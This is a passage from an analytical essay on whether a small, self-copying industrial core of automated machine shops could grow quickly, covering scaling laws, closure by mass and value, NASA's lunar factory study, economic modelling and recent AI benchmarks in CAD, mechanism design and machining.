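The input mix is also less reliable than it looks, because Feynman scaled it from the materials used by the whole American economy, where much of the steel goes into buildings and vehicles. The Autofac may need a different mix. Its mill, lathe, grinder and two-armed robot need about 20 motors. If each motor contains 40 grams of copper, the motors use 0.8 of the 1.2 kilograms, leaving 0.4 kilograms for things like electronics and grinding wheels.

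Even if the mix is right, measuring closure by mass makes Autofacs look more self-sufficient than they are. If they eventually made their own steel, closure would reach 92 percent, but the missing 8 percent would include nearly everything that is hard to make. A commenter suggested measuring by sale value or number of workers instead. Feynman accepted that the small parts are worth far more per kilogram than the steel.

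### Is a machine one-fifth the size five times as fast?

Feynman took the scaling correction from Eric Drexler, whose 1992 book *Nanosystems* gives rules for how machines change with size. Union College's teaching notes, *Scaling of Classical Mechanical Systems*, summarise these rules. Parts of any size can move at the same speed, so moving a fifth of the distance takes a fifth of the time.

Cutting metal can follow the same rule. A part at one-fifth scale has 1/125 of the volume. A one-fifth-scale cutter makes a cut a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, so if it moves along the part at the same speed as a full-size one, it removes 1/25 as much metal per minute. The job therefore takes a fifth of the time. This requires the cutter to spin five times as fast and each tooth to take a chip a fifth as thick.

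The higher spindle speed needed for smaller cutters is manageable at Feynman's scale. A common 10-millimetre cutter becomes a 2-millimetre one, which must turn about 21,000 times a minute to cut at 130 metres a minute. Small ball-bearing spindles can reach that speed. Much smaller cutters are harder to drive. Ahmed and Bediz (2026), in *Design Framework and Manufacturing of an Active Magnetic Bearing Spindle*, calculate that a 0.2-millimetre cutter needs about 207,000 turns a minute for the same cutting speed. Friction and heat become serious problems for ordinary ball bearings at such speeds, so they built a spindle that floats on magnets, and even then settled for 110,000 turns a minute.

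Thin chips are more of a worry, because no chip forms below a minimum thickness, according to Ducobu, Rivière-Lorphèvre and Filippi (2013) in *Chip Formation in Micro-cutting*. A tooth that used to cut chips a tenth of a millimetre thick would cut them a fiftieth of a millimetre thick. That should still cut cleanly, but light finishing cuts could come close to the limit. Small features would be affected first. A 4-millimetre screw would shrink to 0.8 millimetres, and the Autofac would need micro-milling to cut features that small. The reliability of micro-milling is still "a major challenge", according to Ullah, Rehan and colleagues (2025) in *A comprehensive review of micro-milling*.

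Feynman also assumes that accuracy stays the same in proportion to size. If a bearing needs a fit within 10 thousandths of a millimetre, one a fifth of the size would need a fit within 2 thousandths, and tools made by the previous Autofac would have to achieve it. Nanyang Technological University's *Scaling laws examples*, a lecture slide, instead lists an important decrease in relative accuracy as products shrink. The Autofac could use looser bearings, but its cuts would then be rougher.

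Motors scale down badly, as Feynman acknowledges. According to Union College's *Scaling of Electromagnetic Systems*, the magnetic force between two current-carrying wires falls with the fourth power of size, so at one-fifth scale it is 625 times weaker. The force needed for cutting falls only 25-fold, which leaves a 25-fold shortfall. Permanent magnets reduce this to about fivefold because they keep their strength when they shrink. Small motors also cool more easily, so they can carry more current for their size. The Autofac still needs motors that are large for its frame and contain more copper, and it has more reason than a full-size shop to use rare-earth magnets.

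Wear has little effect on the growth rate. By Drexler's rules, a machine a fifth of the size wears out in a fifth of the time, but it also makes each copy in a fifth of the time, so it makes the same number of copies before it wears out. Feynman expects that number to be at least seven.

Some of the machinist's year goes on work that doesn't involve moving parts over a distance, such as measuring, working out why a part came out wrong, and deciding what to do next. If half the year went on work that takes the same time at any size, the scale correction would be 0.6 instead of 0.2, and a copy would take nearly 16 weeks.

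Japanese engineers have built a comparable set of machines at an even smaller scale. *Design of a Microfactory* describes a tiny lathe from 1996 that cut metal unexpectedly well, which encouraged its designers to build the rest of a miniature factory. Tanaka, Ashida and colleagues (2000) report in *Development of a Machining Microfactory* that the factory had a lathe, a mill, a press, a transfer arm and a two-fingered hand, and that it machined and assembled a miniature ball bearing. They designed the next version to fit in a suitcase.

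This is good evidence that small machine tools can cut and assemble real parts, but the evidence on their speed is discouraging. Ten years after the bearing, members of the same group wrote in *A study on eco-efficiency of a downsized modular manufacturing system* (Mishima, Kondoh and colleagues, 2010) that "productivity is always the bottleneck" when manufacturers consider small machines for practical production. The cause may be slow handling rather than slow cutting, but an Autofac has to handle parts as well as cut them.

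### How long is a machinist's year?

The starting figure of one year is more doubtful than any of the corrections. Feynman considers it too high, because the price of a machine shop also covers transport, marketing and profit, and he counted all of that as labour. But the price reflects how lathes are built today, with castings from large foundries and bearings from factories that make balls by the million. A machinist with one grinder and a ball-making attachment would need far more time per bearing. Feynman allows for this when he warns that he may have forgotten some marvellous machine that saves a lot of labour.

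His choice of high-speed steel cutters adds to the problem. Today's prices are based on carbide cutters. High-speed steel cuts at a quarter of the speed, which would cancel most of the gain in cutting that comes from the small size.

If general-purpose tools needed five times as many hours as estimated from the price, a copy would take six months instead of five weeks. With the weaker scale correction as well, it would take about a year and a half. That would still be very fast for a set of industries, but it leaves much less room for further errors. Each copy would also use about 15 times as much electricity if the box draws the 3 kilowatts that Feynman expects, and electricity is already a large part of his costs.

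### Simple machines or efficient ones?

Several readers objected to simplifying at all. One argued that manufacturers use carbide, injection-moulded plastic and occasional human maintenance because specialists have found them cheaper, so a design without them should copy itself less efficiently than the existing economy does. Feynman answered that he was trying to minimise copying time, and could tolerate waste as long as the Autofac's products were worth more than its supplies. He thinks it could work with about six alloys and four sizes of machine screw.

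Another reader proposed a single system a thousand times larger, delivered by container ship, with room for specialised equipment. Feynman replied by comparing the growth of one Autofac with that of one robot-run shop of normal size, which weighs 125 times as much and takes 25 weeks to copy itself. After a year there would be about 1,000 Autofacs weighing 50 tonnes in total, and four shops weighing 25 tonnes in total. After two years the Autofacs would weigh 50,000 tonnes and the shops 100 tonnes.

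The arithmetic is right, but the Autofac outgrows the large shop only because of the fivefold gain from scaling. Without it, both would double every 25 weeks, and the large shop would keep its head start and better tools. With a modest gain, small machines might still be better for simple parts, and larger ones for rolling wide sheet and punching laminations. Feynman allows for this mix, since an Autofac could build a somewhat bigger Autofac, and he says he could build a rolling mill once he had scaled up.

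The commenter with experience of automated machining objected for a different reason. This reader wrote that being able to make almost any metal part would be valuable, but would not be enough for the machines to reproduce themselves, because each requirement leads to more. Furnaces need linings, and steel parts need coatings against rust, which may need nickel or chromium. Wire needs dies, and making those dies takes spark erosion.

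The same commenter also suggested shortening the list by using hydraulics, which anithite favours too. Most computer-controlled machines have a precise electric motor, with its own power electronics, for every direction of movement. A hydraulic machine could instead use one big pump to supply pressurised oil to many cylinders, with only a small motor on each valve. Oil pressure could also support the sliding and rotating parts, so the machine would need no hardened balls. Nor would it need precision ball screws or the gears in robot joints. To measure position, it could use the kind of electrical sensor found in digital calipers, which needs little more than a printed circuit board.

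Hydraulics would waste more energy, which is acceptable in a fast-growing core if the machines are cheaper. Excavators show that hydraulics are strong and durable. Precision is harder to achieve because control valves need very close fits, and the oil has to stay clean and not leak past the seals, many of which are rubber or plastic. Both anithite and the commenter cite Boston Dynamics' hydraulic Atlas robot, which the company replaced with an electric version in 2024. With hydraulics, the core would buy fewer electronics and magnets but spend more on oil and seals. It would also need more precise metalwork, which suits a core that is good at metalwork.

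### Machines that have made their own kind

In 2008 the RepRap project announced that its 3D printer had copied itself. *Machine replicates itself*, a post on Michael Nielsen's blog, noted that the printer had made only the parts unique to its design and that people had to add the standard parts by hand. In a printer of this type, the standard parts include the motors, steel rods and electronics. People also assembled the printers, and one of Feynman's readers, who had built one, thought many steps would be very hard for a robot of similar size.

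Industry has come closer. Between 1973 and 1976, the Japanese government supported a study of a factory in which 10 people would do the work of about 750 and make some 2,000 different parts. Its stated goals included "self-reproduction". No such factory followed directly, but in January 1981 Fujitsu Fanuc, a maker of machine-tool controls and robots, opened a $38 million plant near Lake Yamanaka where robots made other robots. Freitas and Merkle report that the plant ran unattended for one or two shifts out of three. Fanuc expected 100 staff to produce $70 million of goods in the first year. After five years, it expected 200 staff to produce $300 million a year, with less than a tenth of the usual workforce for that output.

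The plant lost money and closed. Fanuc tried again in April 1998 with a factory in which a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots. It used a three-dimensional vision sensor and six force sensors to correct for slightly misplaced parts. Freitas and Merkle regard these robots as self-replicating in effect, but only when someone supplies the parts.

Machine-tool makers have automated a different part of the loop, the cutting of parts for machine tools. Yamazaki Mazak used automated groups of machine tools to cut components for the same kind of machine tools. Haas Automation in California built more than 600 computer-controlled machine tools in October 2000. Its machine shop ran two shifts, the second almost without people, while assembly ran only one. By 2002 Fanuc was selling a robot cell that could machine parts for 72 hours unattended.

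In all of these factories, automation went furthest in cutting metal. People still did most of the wiring, sensor fitting and similar assembly work when Freitas and Merkle surveyed the field in 2004. Engineers also had to design and debug each automated line for its particular product.

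## How many other industries would the core have to include?

The hardest objection to anithite's idea is that nearly every industry depends on the same staples, such as steel, concrete and copper wire, so a separate core would need most of a large country's industries. The reader who raised it added that an outback site would have to make these staples at close to world prices. The 1/(1 − x) ceiling would also apply inside the site, because any job that machines couldn't do would hold back the core as it does the whole economy.

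The list of industries grows quickly. A foundry needs moulding sand to cast the bed of a lathe. The sand comes from a quarry by truck, the truck needs tyres, and the tyres contain synthetic rubber made from oil, so the machine shop depends on an oil refinery.

But steelmaking can do without many of the industries that use steel. Piano factories, for example, use steel wire but make nothing that steelworks need. A commenter on Feynman's design wrote that an economy without pianos, piano makers or piano teachers would be sadder, but simpler and probably more productive. A core can leave out anything that its own industries don't use, directly or indirectly.

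That was part of anithite's reason for expecting the core to be much smaller than today's manufacturing, most of which serves consumers. Some industries, such as semiconductors, could also be added later. Both can be right, since the reader was talking about how many kinds of industry a core needs and anithite mainly about how much they would have to produce. A core could need hundreds of kinds of industry and still be a small part of the economy.

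The core doesn't have to make its own basic materials, such as steel, at the start, either. The world makes nearly 2 billion tons of steel a year. A core that used a million tons a year could double in size seven times and still need only about 7 percent of current world output.

But each industry the core includes has a smallest practical size. Small batches of molten steel lose heat too fast, so Feynman guessed that a mill should melt at least a cubic metre at a time. He estimated that one mill making five such batches a day could supply 15,000 of his one-metre machine shops, which would weigh 750 tons in total. Commercial mills are far larger. A core with many kinds of industry therefore can't be very small, even if it needs only a little from each.

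### NASA's lunar factory

NASA's 1980 summer study is still one of the few attempts to design a complete core. The team wanted to land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon that would make another 100 tons of its own components every year. In the design that Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe, robots would dig up lunar soil and melt some of it into basalt slabs for the factory floor. A chemical sector would separate the soil into useful elements, a fabrication sector would turn them into parts, and an assembly sector would put the parts together. A roof of solar cells would supply 1.7 megawatts of power, and a central computer would run the 120-metre-wide site.

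Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that a factory could make 90 to 96 percent of what it needed. According to Freitas and Merkle, the NASA team aimed for 100 percent of materials, parts and energy, though people on Earth could still supply some of the control. The seed included a chip-making plant with an estimated mass of 7 tons. That estimate now looks very optimistic, because a single machine for printing the most advanced chips weighs more than the whole seed, although simpler chips need much less equipment.

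The team assumed both the 100-ton figure and the one-year copying time. It chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly land that much, roughly four Apollo payloads, and partly because some equipment would not work well at a smaller size. For example, the smallest practical plant for extracting elements with acid weighed about a ton, and the design needed two plants of 1.25 tons each. Freitas and Zachary call the numbers crude estimates and present the design as a proof of principle.

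### How the team calculated closure

The most careful calculation was about chemical elements. For each element, Freitas and Zachary worked out how much soil the factory must process to make one ton of itself:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, assumed to be 93 percent for every element. If the factory extracts all its elements in sequence from the same soil, the element scarcest relative to need determines how much soil it must dig.

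They tried three lists of ingredients. The first came from the materials that American industry used in the 1970s, the second from the average American's use of non-fuel minerals, and the third from the design of the lunar factory.

| List of ingredients | Number of elements | Tons of soil per ton of factory, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| American industry | 84 | 2,984 |
| Average American's non-fuel minerals | 28 | 1,631 |
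| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 |

With all three lists, the factory could reach 90 percent closure by processing only 2 to 14 tons of soil per ton of factory. Nearly all the digging would be for the last few percent of closure. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it might be cheaper to import 5 to 10 percent of the mass from Earth, or to design the factory around elements common in the soil.

But the missing few percent might be indispensable. Suppose that a factory is 0.1 percent copper and that the soil contains 10 grams of copper per ton. Each ton of factory needs a kilogram of copper, but the 14 tons of soil processed to build it yield 130 grams. If every other element is plentiful, closure is 99.9 percent, yet the factory has only 13 percent of the copper it needs for its wiring.

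Having the right elements is also much easier than having the right parts. A heap of iron, silicon and aluminium in the correct proportions would score 100 percent on this test. To check for parts, designers have to ask whether the factory can make every kind of part, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. A lathe and grinder might be able to make ball bearings, but so slowly that the core never grows.

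Freitas and Merkle compare the design problem to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters. Changing "nine" to "ten" changes the letters in the sentence, so the writer has to count again. Similarly, adding a machine to make a missing part adds new parts to the list, and some of those may need further machines to make them.

According to Freitas and Zachary, this process ends only if each part on the list requires, on average, less than one new kind of part. If the average stays at 0.5, the final list is twice as long as the original; at 0.9 it is ten times as long, and at 0.99 a hundred times. If the average stays at 1 or above, the list never ends. In the real economy the list does end, because factories already make all the parts of other factories. But Freitas and Zachary wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and the later designs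 discussed below don't establish it.

### Closure by mass, value and number of parts

Space engineers usually measure closure by mass because launch costs depend on weight. On Earth, as with Feynman's Autofac, measuring by mass overstates closure, because the missing parts tend to be light and expensive.

Suppose a machine tool weighs 1,000 kilograms. The core makes 960 kilograms of metal parts, worth $9,600 at $10 a kilogram. It buys the other 40 kilograms for $9,600, spending $600 on 30 kilograms of hoses, seals and cable and $9,000 on 10 kilograms of electronics and sensors. If the machine has 1,000 parts and the core buys 600 of them, closure is 96 percent by mass, 50 percent by value and 40 percent by number of parts.

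If the core also made the hoses, seals and cable, it would produce 99 percent of each machine by mass but only 53 percent by value. It would still have to spend $9,000 per machine on parts from outside. Assuming that a machine sells for the value of its parts, the core would have to sell nearly half the machines it makes to cover that expense.

Friedman, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, calculates that 96 percent closure would be a great success for a lunar factory, because Earth would have to send only a twenty-fifth of the weight. But he points out that making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment, so chips are a poor choice for a new factory to make itself. They are at the top of everyone's list of "vitamins", the parts a factory has to get from outside. The term comes from human diet, because people can reproduce but, unlike most vertebrates, have to get vitamin C from food.

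Even a small percentage of imported parts becomes a large cargo if a lunar factory keeps doubling. At 96 percent closure, each new 100-ton factory needs 4 tons from Earth. The tenth doubling adds 512 factories, which need 2,048 tons. On Earth, the core's purchases would also double, but so would the output that could pay for them, so they would take the same share of its income unless prices changed. Its owners would therefore have less need than lunar engineers to make everything themselves, at least while suppliers could keep up.

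### What later designs would import

Later designers have mostly given up on making everything from the start. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, describe a lunar industry that starts with machines from Earth and gradually makes more of its own equipment. They estimate that it could reach full closure with as little as 12 tons landed from Earth over about 20 years. It would then have 156 tons of equipment, including 60 humanoid robots. In a version with faster manufacturing, the industry receives 41 tons from Earth and ends up with as much as 40,000 tons.

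The industry first imports whole machines from Earth, then only boxes of electronics, and then only chips. It can't rely on imported chips forever, because Metzger and colleagues expect that even these would become too expensive to launch within a few decades of exponential growth. They call their assessment very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of having people operate the robots from Earth.

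The landed weight is so small because the industry starts with only part of the full set of machines. According to *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), a factory with 80 percent closure would be lighter than one with full closure because it would need fewer kinds of manufacturing process. However, Earth has to supply a fifth of the mass of every copy of the 80 percent factory.

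A design for self-copying space probes divides the work in much the same way as Feynman's machine shop. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) concludes that a probe could in theory make all its own systems, but recommends bringing some components from Earth for practical reasons. The probe would make its structures, brackets, connectors, antennas and other mechanical parts. It would bring computers, chips, sensors, radios, solar cells, and the lasers and optics for its 3D printers. The probe's designers were trying to save launch weight, while Feynman was trying to save time. Electronics and optics seem hard to include whatever the purpose of the design.

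Metzger and colleagues also drop the requirement that all the machines be in one place. A single laboratory on the Moon could make chips for every other site, in a building with room to expand. This would also suit a core on Earth, where specialised sites could trade with one another as factories do now. The outback site would then not need a chip plant and an oil refinery beside its mine, though the sites together would still need the full range of industries.

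### Which industries would grow the most?

Binder's estimate of the fastest-growing automated economy comes at the question from the opposite direction, because it starts with the whole American economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these shares of total output by value for the main industries:

| Industry | Present share | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
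| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | — | 1.4% |
| Data centres | — | 0.5% |

The six existing industries in the table account for about 10 percent of output today and 62 percent in the fastest-growing economy. This is good evidence for anithite's view that the core would be much smaller than the present economy. The overlap between the core and the present economy may be even smaller than 10 percent, because construction today includes homes, shops and offices.

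The table suggests that a core of three industries would be too narrow. Machinery and fabricated metals, which include machine tools and most sheet-metal work, make up less than a quarter of the output. Construction is bigger than machinery. About 36 percent of the output comes from industries outside the table, such as energy, mining and electrical equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also lists roads, bridges and silicon refineries among the things that an automated economy would need.

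Robots make up only 1.4 percent of output because Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body, working nearly all the time, replaces about four full-time workers. American statistics have no separate industry for such robots, so he estimated their inputs by combining 40 percent machinery, 30 percent electronics, 20 percent motor vehicles and 10 percent electrical equipment. This makes the robot share less certain than the shares for industries that already exist. Even if it were several times higher, most of the output would still be buildings, machines and materials.

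Binder used 398 industries from the national tables, added robots and computing, and solved for their weights. The result is evidence about a broad industrial economy, not a small core. The method can't easily show which of the 400 industries a core could do without, because it assumes that each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions. If steelmaking uses a cent's worth of some service per dollar of steel, the calculation includes the industry that provides that service, even if steelmakers could manage without it.

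He also assumes no foreign trade. American factories buy many machine tools and chips from abroad, and the calculation treats these as if the country made them itself by its usual methods. Freitas and Merkle cite American factories as proof that full closure is possible, but these imports make the example less secure. The world economy is a safer example, since it has no outside suppliers.

The number of industries also depends on how finely statisticians divide them. Binder uses 398 American industries in his main calculation, 71 in another, and 45 when he compares countries. A single industry can include products that need very different factories. American statisticians, for instance, put solar cells and computer processors in the same semiconductor industry, so a core that includes that industry might be able to make solar cells but no processors.

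### What a simpler range of products saves and costs

If machines do all the work, a core can be simplified without losing efficiency by leaving out things that only people need. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes from the tables purchases that exist because companies employ humans, such as staff lunches, payroll systems and driver's cabs. The largest savings come from offices and other commercial buildings. He is more confident about these cuts than about any other change he considers there.

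A core could also make fewer models of each product. If its machines need motors of between 1 and 16 kilowatts, for example, a maker could offer just five sizes, of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 kilowatts. Engineers would have only five sets of tooling to design and debug, and each production line would make far more motors of the same kind. But many motors would be bigger than necessary. If the machines' needs are spread evenly between one size and the next, the motors would average a third more power than the machines need. With nine sizes, each about 1.4 times the last, the excess falls to about 17 percent.

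Using fewer kinds of alloy and fastener likewise leaves the core with fewer furnace recipes and thread-cutting tools to maintain, but makes some parts heavier or quicker to wear out than they otherwise would be. It also makes Freitas and Zachary's condition easier to meet, because a new machine that uses the core's standard bearings and screws needs fewer new kinds of part.

Using fewer elements can greatly reduce the digging needed for full closure. NASA's design used 18 elements and required one sixty-sixth as much digging as supplying the 84 that American industry uses.

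Replacing whole technologies is more expensive. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting* (2017), Ellery proposes a short list of lunar materials for a self-copying machine. Steel would replace aluminium and titanium in structures, and electromagnets would replace rare-earth magnets in motors. Wire would be made of nickel or an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. Silicone would replace most plastic and rubber, and vacuum tubes would replace chips.

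Some of these substitutes are much worse than the originals. Nickel wire has about four times the resistance of copper wire of the same thickness, and alloy wire has nearly thirty times as much. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, used about 18,000 vacuum tubes, weighed around 30 tons and drew some 150 kilowatts. A chip costing a few dollars now does far more. Ellery hopes to avoid needing a conventional computer by building simple networks of artificial neurons from tubes. His group steered a small rover around obstacles with a two-neuron circuit, but had not yet 3D-printed any electronics. He also expects printed motors to perform worse than ordinary ones at first.

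Metzger and colleagues deliberately accept a similar loss. Their lunar industry would begin by making machines at about the level of the 1700s from poor materials, so its second generation of equipment would be worse than the first. Metzger and colleagues expect the industry to catch up within decades because its engineers would already know how to make better machines.

Some simple methods may be the better choice for a core, even if they would lose money in a modern factory. Manufacturers already use the cheapest methods they can find, which is a good argument against simplifying Feynman's design at today's prices. But they chose those methods when labour was expensive and investors accepted low returns, which favoured elaborate, long-lasting equipment that saves on workers. Binder finds that older American methods often tied up less capital per unit of output. When he models an automated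 economy that can use methods from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, it tends to use the oldest ones for heavy industrial goods.

Without wages or robots, the invented core from the section on growth needed 80 cents of capital per dollar of yearly output and grew by 40 percent a year. If simpler machines raised the capital it needed by a quarter, to $1.00, growth would fall to 30 percent. If they doubled it, growth would fall to 15 percent. Moderately inefficient machines would therefore be worth accepting to avoid an input whose supply grew by only 10 percent a year, but a core that replaced every difficult part with something much worse could grow more slowly than one that kept buying those parts.

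## Can AI do the engineering?

A core with hundreds of kinds of industry would need a great deal of engineering. Someone would have to design its simplified machines, work out how to make each part, and keep the production lines running. Designing a lathe takes the same effort whether the core builds ten or ten thousand, so the core could grow for a long time with human designers. But every new factory has its own faults, and if people had to find and fix them all, the core would need more engineers each time it doubled.

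### From a drawing to a working production line

Suppose the core needs a steel housing for a motor bearing. An engineer first decides on the housing's shape and how tightly the bearing should fit, then chooses how to make the housing. A foundry could cast it roughly to shape, or a milling machine could cut it from a solid block, which takes less preparation but wastes metal.

Most mills now follow a computer program, so someone has to choose the cutters, their speeds and the order of the cuts, and then set the path of each cutter. Engineers also design a fixture, which clamps the block in the same position every time. It has to hold the block firmly without bending it or getting in the cutter's way.

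The first housings may still come out wrong. If the hole for the bearing is a twentieth of a millimetre off centre, the cause could be a worn cutter, a metal chip trapped under the block, a machine that has expanded as it warmed up, or a mistake in the program. An engineer has to find the cause, and then has to keep the process stable as cutters wear and the hardness of the steel varies from batch to batch.

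### Why full automation has failed

Manufacturers have been trying for decades to build factories that run without workers. In the comments on *The Economy is a Graph, Not a Pipeline*, anithite explains their failures with O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. When a product needs many steps and all must succeed, one weak step can ruin it.

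Suppose a production line has 1,000 steps that fail independently. If each step works 99.99 percent of the time, all 1,000 succeed together about 90 percent of the time. If each step works 99.9 percent of the time, that falls to about 37 percent.

Engineers also keep changing processes, and anithite says that bad engineers can't tell whether their changes helped. A good change might take a process from 99.99 to 99.995 percent reliable, while a bad one might lower it to 99.9 percent. Enough bad changes slowly ruin the process, until the failures are so obvious that even a bad engineer knows to undo them.

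On a long production line, a bad change is very hard to detect. If the success rate of one of the 1,000 steps falls from 99.99 to 99.9 percent, the share of products that come out right falls from 90.5 to 90.4 percent. After a hundred such changes to different steps, the share is down to 83 percent, and it is hard to tell which changes caused the drop.

Counting the failures of each step separately would help a lot. At one cycle a minute, the worsened step would fail about ten times a week instead of once. Improvements take longer to confirm. An increase in reliability from 99.99 to 99.995 percent means one failure every two weeks instead of one a week, so it would take roughly four months of records to be fairly sure of it. Chip makers collect data in this detail because their processes would not work otherwise, but the engineer thinks most other manufacturers almost never do.

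The commenter on Feynman's design who had worked in automated machining described a company that had tried for more than ten years to fully automate its production. Its robot-served machine tools often ran for six hours or more without anyone touching them. But sometimes a machine measured a part that wasn't quite clean, the false measurement led to a wrong adjustment, and the next part or two were scrap. Software lost the measurements from a whole production run, so staff had to stop and measure 100 parts again. Two robots developed faults because their badly routed wires flexed too much. Driverless carts meant to carry parts between machines stood idle for over ten years.

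Even so, the automated machines were more productive than manual ones, and the company made a lot of money. That points to a second reason why full automation is rare. Once a factory has automated most of its work, a few operators may cost less than the engineering needed to remove the last faults.

Cheap, competent engineering would help in either case. It could make each step more reliable, or help the line catch its own failures, which people mostly do today. If each of 1,000 steps works 99.9 percent of the time, all of them succeed together only 37 percent of the time. If the line also detects and successfully redoes 99 of every 100 failures, that rises to 99 percent.

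### Designing the machines that make the products

Eric Drexler, whose scaling rules Feynman used, also regards engineering as the decisive step. In *Toward deep automation* he argues that automating the design and construction of production machines matters more than automating production itself. Specialised machinery can be far more productive than general-purpose robots, but its design and components are expensive.

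Drexler gives the example of a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A factory could use 1,000 robots that each perform all the motions, or pass the product along a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each perform one. He supposes that a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast. If a robot costs $50,000 and takes a second per motion, the 1,000 robots cost $50 million and finish one product a second. The chain costs $500,000 and finishes ten a second, so it makes a thousand times as much per dollar of equipment.

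The ratios are assumptions, and the chain's advantage depends on making very large numbers of the same thing. The chain costs as much as ten robots, which could make about 315,000 of the product if they ran all year. A core that needed fewer than that would spend less by using robots, even if the chain cost nothing to design. A young core needs small numbers of many different parts, so it would probably start with general-purpose machines and add specialised ones as it grew. Using only a few sizes of motor and screw would let it add specialised machines sooner.

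The specialised machines contain many unique parts. Computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers can make these with little labour once someone has programmed them. Drexler thinks this programming is usually straightforward to automate if designers keep to shapes the tools can make, so he expects the largest gains to come when AI takes over machine design. Assembling the machines is harder to automate, but he thinks this matters less because it happens rarely. A core would assemble machines more often, because they are its main product.

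### Tests of mechanical design

In April 2025, an AI researcher who had once machined rocket-engine parts published a test in which leading large language models (LLMs) had to plan how to make a small brass part from a picture, a job most machinists would consider routine. Most of the models missed plainly visible holes and flat faces. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the features in about a quarter of its attempts, but then proposed physically impossible steps, such as clamping the part by the end that needed drilling. As late as January 2026, anithite wrote that "Current LLMs can't design anything mechanical".

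Engineers draw parts in computer-aided design (CAD) software, and language models can now do this by writing code that builds up the shape. Stevenson (2026) reported in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* that models were nearing a perfect score on the BenchCAD test by September 2026. A new version of the test followed in October. Its main part has 100 cases, which include wiring circuit boards and rebuilding parts and assemblies from engineering drawings.

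*BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.444 out of 1 on version 2.1 of BenchCAD, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 0.835. Both used Anthropic's own software tools; with the test's standard tools, Fable 5.2 scored 0.754. Stevenson adds that such scores don't prove AI will be creating whole machines within months. Other tests are changing just as quickly. Parametric CAD Bench first appeared in May 2026 and is already on its third version (*Parametric CAD Bench v3*, 2026).

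Inventing a mechanism that works is harder than redrawing a part. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to design 46 mechanisms, from clamps and scissors to a coin sorter. Each request described what the mechanism should do but left the model to decide how. The model had one attempt of up to three hours, in which it could test and revise its design. The finished design passed only if it performed every required operation in a physics simulation without any parts overlapping.

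| Model | Simple (11) | Medium (20) | Complex (15) | All 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 18 | 5 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 12 | 1 | 22 |
| Grok 4.6 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |

The models needed good tests to do this well. When they had to devise their own checks without a ready-made simulator, GPT-6 Astra solved 1 of the 46 and Grok solved 3. With a simulator but no set tests, Astra solved 8 and Grok solved 10. In one failure, Astra tested an alarm clock's timekeeping and striker separately, but in the finished clock the hour wheel ran into the alarm lever.

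The scores in the table come from runs in which the software tested every required function and reported exactly what had failed. One gripper Fable designed picked up a block, held it and put it down, but the block then tipped over and the gripper missed it on the second grasp. Fable widened the gripping pads and the block's support and reduced the closing force, and the new version passed. This is ordinary engineering work, and finding faults in a factory is much the same, although a factory seldom gives such clear feedback.

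Poor vision also matters less than the brass-part test suggested. Astra still solved 20 of the mechanisms when it couldn't look at images of its designs, because it could work out positions and clearances from the CAD program and the simulation. Models are still weak when they have only a picture to work from. The researcher who devised the brass-part test tried later models, including Claude Fable 5, and saw essentially no progress in their physical reasoning.

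In a separate run, Grok had up to eight attempts at each mechanism and could look back at its earlier ones. It solved 36, more than Fable did with one attempt at each. This is encouraging for a core, which needs only one good design of each machine and can tolerate many failed attempts in simulation.

But a machine tool is much harder to design than most of these mechanisms. A lathe must also be stiff and accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre or better. All four models did worst on designs whose parts had to catch, slide or release, and none solved the coin sorter or the music box. Zhang and colleagues printed and assembled several of the designs, including a two-digit counter and a timer, but they warn that friction, loose tolerances and misaligned parts can jam a real mechanism that ran smoothly in simulation.

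Large assemblies may be harder still. *IndustryForge-27B* (2026), which introduced a specialised CAD model in July, found that general-purpose models scored close to zero on products with many parts. It attributes this to the fact that nearly all public CAD data shows single parts, so the models were trained on few examples of how parts fit together. The autumn results look much better, but the tests differ too much to tell how much of the improvement is progress.

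AI has also improved quickly at designing electronics. In late 2025 Anthropic's models could not reliably lay out a circuit board. By November 2026 Claude had designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry, according to Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026). Claude also chose the components, wrote the built-in software and designed 3D-printable cases. A core would need this skill to design its machines' controllers, even while it bought the chips.

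### Programming the machine tools

A finished design still has to be turned into a program for a machine tool. *MillBill* (2026) compares several ways of writing this program on 100 parts from a public CAD library, 90 of which need milling from more than one side. It scores each method by the share of a part's surface that is within a tenth of a millimetre of the design after simulated cutting.

In the MillBill system, a fairly small language model, Qwen3.8-27B, chooses the operations, cutters and speeds. Conventional geometry software then calculates the paths, simulates the cutting and sends back a list of errors.

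| System | Surface within 0.1 mm |
|---|---|
| MillBill | 97.4% |
| MillBill without its language model | 97.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code | 7.9% |

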